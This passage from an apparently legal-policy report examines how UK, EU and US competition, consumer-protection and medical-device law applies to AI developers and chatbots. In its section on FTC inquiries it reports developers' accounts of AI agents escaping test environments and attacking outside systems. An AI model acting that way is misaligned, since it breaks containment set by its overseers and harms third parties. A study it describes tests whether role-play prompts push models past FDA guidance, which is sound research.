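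The CMA spent much longer on Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and for years had been its only supplier of computing power. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dates Microsoft's material influence to 2019. The CMA did not think the investment worth reviewing that year, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review it. The CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

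The CMA began looking into this after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, and within days the board took him back. From the documents, the CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and a large majority of OpenAI's own staff had threatened to resign. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, but in September 2024 it changed its account and described the levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs.

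Microsoft and OpenAI also changed their contracts while the CMA was examining their partnership. In January 2025 they relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, although Microsoft kept that exclusivity for OpenAI's API business. In March the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, and that the CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership.

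| Deal | Change of control | Size of the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | Yes, through staff, know-how and a licence | Above 25 per cent, counting ChatGPT | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Not decided | Too small on both measures | No power to review |
| Google–Anthropic | No material influence | Turnover too low; share not decided | No power to review |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | None since 2019 | Not decided | No power to review |

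Of these four deals, the CMA could judge only one on its merits, and it involved the weakest developer. Critics suspected political influence in the Microsoft–OpenAI decision. The government had replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 with a former head of Amazon's UK business, and Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, as TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports. The CMA's published reasons can be explained without political influence, because the CMA had missed its chance in 2019 and then faced a much harder test. Its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

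Parliament has since made it easier to meet the size condition in some cases. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the turnover threshold to £100 million from January 2025, but it created a new test for large buyers. A company with a third of some UK market and a UK turnover above £350 million can now meet the condition even if the business it buys into has only a modest link to the UK. A software company of Microsoft's size could no longer avoid merger review because a developer had low UK revenue, though it could still do so if its contract gave it no influence over the developer's policy.

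### Meta's rules for rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Competition law also covers company conduct that doesn't involve a merger. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position, for example by shutting rivals out of a market. Holding such a position is lawful, so an authority has to prove both the dominance and the abuse. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, expected that dominance in AI would be impossible to prove for a while, because the technology was new and several companies were competing. The main cases since then have avoided this problem because they are based on a company's existing strength in an older market and concern AI as the next market it might capture.

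WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, lets businesses exchange messages with customers through an API. AI companies used the API to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude providers whose main service was AI. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only general-purpose one on the service.

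Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp when, in December 2025, it ordered Meta to suspend new terms in Italy that barred rival AI assistants from the app. The European Commission then opened its own case that month for the rest of the EU. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission found that the fee had, at first sight, the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

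On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp for AI assistants while it finished its investigation. Such an order, known as interim measures, does not require a final finding of abuse, but the Commission must show a breach "at first sight" and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It asserts both in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta had five working days to bring back the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The order lasts until the case ends or June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

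Meta announced an appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, as OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy. But the Commission was concerned that rivals would have to leave the market before it could decide the case, and that smaller companies would go first. In the full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

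Meta trains general-purpose models, so the order binds an upstream developer. But it binds Meta because of the company's power over messaging, and the companies it protects include other developers. If the patient with weak kidneys asks about her painkiller on WhatsApp, the order gives her a choice of more chatbots than Meta wanted to allow, but it does not make any of them more likely to give her the right dose.

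The Commission took six months from opening the case to imposing interim measures, while the CMA's review of Microsoft and OpenAI took fifteen. That review dealt mainly with jurisdiction, according to *Open and shut* by the law firm Macfarlanes. Interim measures suit a fast-moving market better than a full investigation, but a court may later overturn them, and they preserve competition without settling what the law requires.

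### Google's search remedies and Gemini

A US court has extended the remedies for a search monopoly to a general-purpose AI product. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in general search by paying Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. These agreements kept rivals from gaining the users and data they needed to improve.

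Chatbots were not part of the market that Google had monopolised, but by September 2025, when the judge decided on remedies, people were using them to find information they would once have looked for with a search engine. He reasoned that Google could use the same kind of contract to give its Gemini app the position it had bought for search. His order therefore forbids exclusive distribution contracts for Gemini as well as for Google's search engine, browser and voice assistant. Google must also share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI developers.

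The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions, partly because of the money flowing into AI companies. He thought these companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. Google appealed in January 2026.

The ruling allows a court to restrict a developer's AI product without proof that the developer dominates any AI market, but only if the same company has broken the law in another market. That reasoning could apply to Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon if a court found against them, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which began as AI companies and have no older monopoly to extend.

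### Rules for designated platforms

Proving dominance in each case takes years, so the EU and the UK have passed laws that let an authority designate a powerful platform in advance and then impose duties on it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates large platform companies as "gatekeepers". A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets a financial threshold, such as a market value of €75 billion, and provides one of the services listed in the law to at least 45 million people a month and 10,000 businesses a year in the EU. The list has ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It does not include chatbots or general-purpose models, because the EU adopted the law in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched.

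OpenAI would easily pass the financial threshold, but it is harder to fit its services into the Digital Markets Act's list of core platform services. The Commission could argue that ChatGPT is a virtual assistant, or that its web search makes it a search engine. To add a new category, the Commission would have to investigate the market and propose an amendment to the Act. In 2024 Caffarra doubted that the Act could deal with AI after "a few tweaks", and pointed out that the Commission had not even designated a cloud service. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

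The Act reaches some AI products through the services connected to them. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini, and whether chatbot providers are entitled to the search data that Google must share. Designated companies can delay enforcement by going to court. In June 2026 an EU court sided partly with Meta in a dispute under the Act, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

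The British law is more flexible. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The company must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Act has no fixed list of digital activities, so the CMA could in principle define supplying chatbots or models as one. The CMA then writes conduct requirements for the company, which may promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

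In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put generated answers inside Google's search service, but not the Gemini assistant, an exclusion the CMA said it would keep under review. The regime therefore applies to Google's models when they answer questions on its search page but not in the Gemini app. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers be able to keep their pages out of Google's AI-generated answers.

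Neither the Commission nor the CMA is known to have designated a stand-alone chatbot. Other regulators are interested in the power to write rules for a single company, and the Mills Review of AI in retail finance has asked that sector regulators share that power. But before anyone could use it against a developer, the CMA would have to establish that the developer had entrenched market power, and a developer can cause harm long before then.

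### Finding out what the contracts contain

Competition authorities can demand documents that developers do not publish. The CMA learned on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic, that Google had a side letter giving it rights over Anthropic. The earliest version of the letter dated from October 2022. Without that inquiry, the CMA might not have discovered Google's rights.

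The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Caffarra reports that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to align liability "with capability and control", which she said meant looking upstream for the company best placed to stop a breach.

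In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to the report, Microsoft had obtained equity, revenue shares and some exclusive rights from OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had made comparable deals with Anthropic. The developers had committed to spending a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for developers to change cloud provider, and give investors sensitive information unavailable to their rivals.

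The report did not require anyone to change a contract, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of it. It still gave outsiders their best official account of agreements that the companies had kept largely private. The FTC can also use the same power for consumer protection, so it can ask about more than market structure.

### Competition and safety

The case for relying on competition law rests partly on objections to the alternatives. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are using the dangers of their products to win exemptions from ordinary law. She says they want their own regulator, protection from state legislation and immunity from the antitrust rules against collusion. She sees no need for the immunity, because companies can share safety information without colluding. In her view,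 a cartel of developers would have less to fear from lawsuits and more political power.

She gives competition law a supporting role. She argues that liability for harm creates most of the pressure to build safer products, while antitrust stops companies from colluding to escape that pressure. This is a sound reason to keep the rules against collusion, but it does not give a competition authority the job of judging whether a model is safe.

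Competition can also make developers less careful. A company that delays a model by three months to test it may lose customers to one that does not, and more rivals mean more pressure to release. If the leading developers agreed to delay together, antitrust law would normally forbid the agreement because it restricts what they sell. A safety motive may not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would produce dangerous buildings. EU law is more flexible, since it exempts some restrictive agreements whose benefits reach consumers. Exchanging test results, which Teachout would allow, is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date.

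Remedies that open up a market may also conflict with safety. Caffarra suggests that developers could face the duties of a "common carrier", such as a railway that has to accept all customers on equal terms. This would protect the firm behind the saver's planner from being cut off, but it would also require a developer to justify cutting off a customer it considered reckless. EU law accepts objective justifications for refusing to deal, but Meta failed to persuade the Commission with its technical justifications, which suggests that a developer would need good evidence.

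Safety counts in a competition case as one aspect of quality. When the CMA assessed Inflection, it compared the accuracy of the company's chatbot, Pi, with that of other chatbots. The CMA could object to a merger between two leading developers if it meant they no longer had to compete on the reliability of their medical answers. But if every developer's model recommends the same excessive dose to a patient, the CMA has no case, because that does not reduce competition.

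In its 2023 judgment in Meta's dispute with the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data protection law when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position, provided it cooperates with the data protection authorities. By the same logic, a competition authority might one day treat a dominant developer's breach of a safety rule as evidence of abuse. It would first have to prove that the developer was dominant, and there would have to be a safety rule that applied to the developer.

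## Consumer protection: deception and supplying the means of harm

Consumer law does not require proof of market power, so it applies to a developer with a thousand users as well as to OpenAI. Several authorities, including the FTC, the CMA and Italy's AGCM, enforce both consumer and competition law. Consumer law can reach a developer through what it tells its own users and how it designs its service. It can also reach a developer that gives another business the means to deceive the public, although the FTC has abandoned its main attempt to apply that idea to an AI tool.

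### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the US FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It covers almost any business, whatever its product is for, apart from a few exempt industries such as banks and airlines.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. If a developer advertises its chatbot as a dependable guide to medicines, although its own tests found frequent errors for people with weak kidneys, the advertisement is deceptive even if a patient with weak kidneys gets the right dose. If the developer made no such claim and told the patient plainly that the chatbot makes mistakes,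 a wrong dose is not in itself a deception.

The FTC can find a practice unfair whatever the company claimed about it. The Act defines an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An overdose is a substantial injury. The developer would answer that the patient could have avoided it by asking a pharmacist, as the screen advised, and that the chatbot gives millions of people useful answers. The FTC might reply that the unfair practice was releasing the chatbot without testing its answers about doses, and that consumers gain little from the lack of tests. The outcome could depend on how broadly the FTC describes the practice.

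The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's quickest way to recover consumers' money through the courts. The FTC usually obtains an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. An order can require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition, delete the models it had built with their pictures.

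Most of the FTC's AI cases concern exaggerated claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total for falsely claiming to offer advertisers an AI-powered "active listening" service. The case is relevant to developers that sell access to their models, because they also make claims to business customers.

### Rytr and the means to deceive

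American courts have long held that a business breaches Section 5 if it supplies others with the means to mislead the public. This "means and instrumentalities" doctrine can reach a supplier that never dealt with the person deceived.

The FTC applied it to Rytr, a small company whose AI writing assistant had a function for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the agency charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive and with an unfair practice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI*, the tool wrote detailed reviews from very little input, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC alleged that the function's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning the company from offering any review-generating service. Two commissioners,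 Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

A year later, Ferguson was chairman, and the White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the doctrine: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on the public, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The FTC concluded that Rytr's conduct fit none of them. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, its tool had honest uses, such as giving a real customer a first draft to edit, and the complaint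 did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using the reviews unlawfully. The FTC also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint had not shown a likely injury or weighed it against the tool's benefits.

The criticism of the evidence is strong, since the complaint did not identify any published fake review. Ferguson's broader argument, that the theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, is less convincing because those products do not invent the details of a hotel stay for someone who never went there.

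The order is not a court judgment, and a future FTC could disagree with it. For now, its reasoning protects the developer of a general-purpose model even more than it protects Rytr. If a function made for writing reviews has enough honest uses, so does a model that also drafts letters and checks code. The law firm Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), interprets the decision as ruling out cases based mainly on speculation about what customers might do.

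A developer's knowledge could still make it liable. If it discovers that a customer is running a fake-review business on its model and keeps serving that customer, it falls within the third situation. This gives developers a reason not to look for abuse, because looking makes them more likely to learn of it. The words "reason to know" weaken that incentive, but nobody has tested how far they apply to a company that processes millions of requests a day.

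### FTC inquiries into chatbot companies

The FTC can still question a developer about its own conduct under the reasoning in Rytr. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a long demand for information about the company's privacy and security practices and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The FTC has announced no charges as a result.

In September 2025 the FTC used its section 6(b) power to question seven companies about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored effects on children and teenagers, how they made money from user engagement and what they told parents. Snap's chatbot ran on other companies' models, so the FTC chose companies because they operated a chatbot, whether or not they had trained its model.

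A wider investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It followed reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing one unnamed source, that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

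The marketing materials may prove the most useful to the FTC. When an AI agent breaks into a company's website during a test, that company is not using the developer's product, and the FTC would have to explain how the break-in injured consumers. But if the developer had told its users that it had such agents under control, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case.

The FTC has also proposed using deception law to police how developers adjust their models. In July 2026 it published a draft policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC can therefore claim authority over a model's behaviour without an AI statute, and may use it against changes that a state requires. But every developer steers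 its model, for instance to stop it recommending dangerous doses, and a developer that openly explains how it does this would have a good defence.

### Warnings in Italy and fines in the UK

Italy's AGCM has changed what a developer tells its users. In June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users properly about hallucinations (false or misleading output). DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The AGCM closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek made binding commitments, without finding that the company had broken the law.

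DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to tell people, before they register or pay, that they should check its answers. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations but acknowledged that current technology cannot eliminate them. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed similar cases against Mistral and NOVA AI. The companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

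NOVA AI's Turkish operator, ScaleUp, is an integrator. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that ScaleUp's chatbot relies on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The AGCM made ScaleUp, not its suppliers, responsible for what NOVA AI's users are told. ScaleUp agreed to make clear that it only provides a single interface to several chatbots and does not process their answers.

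A warning informs the patient of the risk but doesn't remove it. After a few weeks she may no longer notice the warning below the chat window, and the developer can cite it if she later complains that the company misled her. Only DeepSeek's promise to invest in better technology concerns the model itself.

The UK's CMA could impose a heavier penalty. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has let it decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. The CMA does not need to give the company strategic market status first.

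The Act also bans some practices, including offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews. A company that advertised a review generator to shops would find it harder to avoid liability under this ban than under the American doctrine. The ban would not obviously cover a general-purpose model that its developer offers for no particular use. The CMA's first cases under its new powers concerned online pricing, and it has announced none against a model developer.

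### Lawsuits by US states

At least ten American states have sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, many of which, unlike Section 5, allow penalties for a first breach. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint has ten counts, names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Besides deceptive trade practices, the complaint alleges negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida's courts, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

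Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, writes Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The states also object to the chatbot's design. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

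OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and that it wants policies for the whole industry. Its point about consistency is fair, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its rivals. But Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, over young people's use of social media, shows that such suits can change a large company's products without a new statute.

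Some remedies the states want go far beyond advertising. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards while the case continues. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state also wants a ban on self-improving models until the company can show that they will act in line with human values. If a court granted these requests, a law about misleading consumers would control how a developer trains and tests models that no consumer has used.

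American courts normally require an injunction to match the breach, so a judge who finds that OpenAI misled users is more likely to order accurate statements, age checks or changes to ChatGPT than outside testing. The states can argue, however, that outside testing is the only reliable way to make a safety claim true. No court has yet ruled on the merits of these cases.

California took a wider approach on 17 November, when it accused OpenAI of being a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety, so the state need not show that the victim used the product or saw an advertisement. Courts disagree about applying it to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465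 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control the pills after selling them.

Suing is also of limited use once a developer runs out of money. Character Technologies, whose companion chatbots several states had been investigating, was in bankruptcy by October 2026. Forty attorneys general asked that any sale of the business include protections for users. They were concerned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

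### The developer's position on each route

Consumer law is strongest against a developer that runs its own app, because the developer is responsible for both the advertising and the warnings. Every government action described here against a model's developer concerns the developer's own service or its safety claims and testing.

If the firm that advertises the saver's retirement planner pays for access to the model, an authority would normally pursue that firm rather than the developer. The developer is directly liable if it misleads the firm about the model, for example by inventing a high score on a test of pension knowledge. If it also supplies that false score for the firm's brochure, it has supplied deceptive marketing material, which the FTC still accepts as a ground for liability. A developer that makes no false claim and doesn't know of a customer's wrongdoing is in a stronger position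 than Rytr was.

A developer that releases its model's weights for download may still be liable for false statements in the documentation it publishes with the model. But it seldom learns that anyone is misusing a copy. An authority could try to show that the model itself is inherently deceptive. That argument might work against a model released specifically to imitate bank staff, but a general-purpose model has too many honest uses for it to succeed.

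## Medical devices: the intended purpose test

A medical device regulator can demand evidence that a product is safe before anyone sells it, which a consumer authority normally cannot. This power covers only medical devices, and software counts as one when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. When the patient with weak kidneys types a medical question into a product, whether anyone had to test its answers first depends on what its maker intended it to do, not on what she asks.

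### Definitions in the US, the EU and the UK

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an article, including any component or accessory, intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body.

Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 by excluding some software that supports clinical decisions (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace. It must work with medical information, either about a patient or more general. Its recommendations must go to a health care professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

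A dosing assistant that shows a hospital pharmacist its calculation and sources might meet all four criteria for the exclusion. A chatbot that tells patients directly how many tablets to take cannot, because patients are not health care professionals. The exclusion therefore removes FDA oversight only where a trained person can catch a mistake.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026 and will now ease enforcement against some software that gives a clinician a single recommended diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the change as promoting innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The law firm Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental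 deregulatory shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The regulation's preamble states that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a hospital.

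Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both under earlier law, show where the boundary lies. The 2012 case concerned a system for recording electrical signals from the brain, which a competitor wanted off the market because it had no medical certification. The court held that a product is not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use, even though doctors could have used this one that way. In 2017 the court held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses or dangerous drug combinations, which is almost exactly what the dosing assistant does.

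Great Britain kept its 2002 regulations, which are based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's current rules. In both, the manufacturer's intention also determines whether a product is a medical device. In March 2023 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to large language models, the type of model behind most chatbots. It considered a model unlikely to be a device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims, but thought a model adapted for medicine or advertised for a medical purpose probably is one.

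### Disclaimers and the evidence against them

Developers of general-purpose models are careful not to claim a medical purpose. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without involving a licensed professional. In 2025 Google's terms for paid access to Gemini barred customers from using the service in clinical practice, or in any way that requires a device regulator's clearance. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses these models for health decisions anyway.

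A usage policy that prohibits medical use is evidence of what the developer intended. It also makes an integrator that sells a dosing assistant anyway look like the company that gave the model a medical purpose. The policy offers less protection if the developer knowingly sells access to dosing-software firms and helps them adapt the model.

American law lets the FDA look past a maker's formal statements about what a product is for. FDA rules define intended use by the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from advertising, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. The maker's knowledge that people use a product for a purpose it never advertised also counts as evidence. That knowledge is not enough on its own when doctors use an already authorised device for something new, but the rules give no such assurance for a product the FDA has never reviewed. JD Supra's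 *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can trigger oversight if its functions suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use.

The FDA relied on a product's design in July 2025, when it sent WHOOP a warning letter about a wristband that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP maintained that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a disclaimer did not change this. The National Law Review reports that, under the wellness guidance the agency revised in January 2026, it no longer intends to focus on products that measure such things as blood pressure.

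The same kinds of evidence exist for chatbots. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical conversations built with 262 physicians. In August it launched GPT-5, which it described as its best model yet for health questions. In January 2026 it reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. A regulator could cite HealthBench as evidence of design, the GPT-5 launch as evidence of marketing, and the usage figure as evidence of known use. The case for a medical purpose would be easier to make in the United States than in the EU, where the definition concentrates on the manufacturer's own statements.

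Known use is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because it would also make every search engine a medical device. Design evidence counts against a developer that tests its model's medical answers and publishes the results, because doing so helps to prove that it intended medical use. A developer that never runs the tests leaves no such evidence, even though its model is probably more dangerous to patients.

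Meanwhile, warnings in models' answers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put medical questions to successive generations of models and found a disclaimer in more than a quarter of answers from 2022 models and in under 1 per cent from 2025 models. A developer can still point to its terms of use, but a patient is much less likely to read those than a warning in an answer.

### Tests for device-like answers

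*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the agency's criteria and told them to comply. They then asked for advice on five clinical scenarios, first about prevention and then about an emergency, and repeated each request five times. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, so the researchers counted a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency as device-like.

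The researchers published their full results in 2025. Every final answer about prevention stayed within the criteria. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 per cent of Llama 3's were device-like, and adding worked examples to the instructions did not change the overall rates. When the researchers posed as a desperate intern who needed help with a patient, GPT-4 gave device-like answers 80 per cent of the time and Llama 3 36 per cent. With the worked examples, GPT-4's rate fell to 68 per cent and Llama 3's rose to 76 per cent.

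The advice was medically sound, though some of it, such as inserting an intravenous line, was suitable only for a trained clinician. The experiment was small, with each percentage based on 25 answers, and developers have long since replaced both models. The most useful lesson is that an integrator that sells a tool for doctors and wants to stay within the American exclusion cannot rely on written instructions to the model, and has to restrict the answers by other means.

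Weissman and colleagues measured the model's output, which is not the same as the developer's intent. No developer told GPT-4 to advise on managing a cardiac arrest, and the developer's policy may have forbidden it. But once a developer knows that its model regularly gives this advice and leaves the model unchanged, the advice starts to look like part of the design.

### Whether chatbots already need approval

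In 2023 Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that chatbots based on large language models require approval as medical devices. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* takes a similar position on the EU, that companies are probably breaking the law when they offer Europeans chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice. Any tool that makes a specific medical claim and gives disease-related advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy is a device and needs strict approval.

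This argument is sound for a start-up that advertises a symptom checker, whoever trained the model behind it. It does not settle the status of a general-purpose chatbot, because it depends on a medical claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers, made this point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), telling the FDA that the word "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition.

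The Chamber is right about the law, and the Court of Justice's ruling on brain signals supports its position. If capability were the test, a pharmacology textbook would need approval, although a textbook, unlike a chatbot, cannot read a patient's kidney results and calculate her dose. The stronger argument for regulators is that they can assess software function by function. The American exclusion applies to each software function, and the Court of Justice's 2017 ruling on dosing software covered only the functions with a medical purpose. A regulator could therefore treat a chatbot's feature for interpreting test results as a device, even while accepting that the chatbot is not a device when it writes letters.

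### Health products from the model developers

That approach matters more now that developers sell products for health. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of its app where users can connect medical records and fitness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI said it supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. At launch it was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

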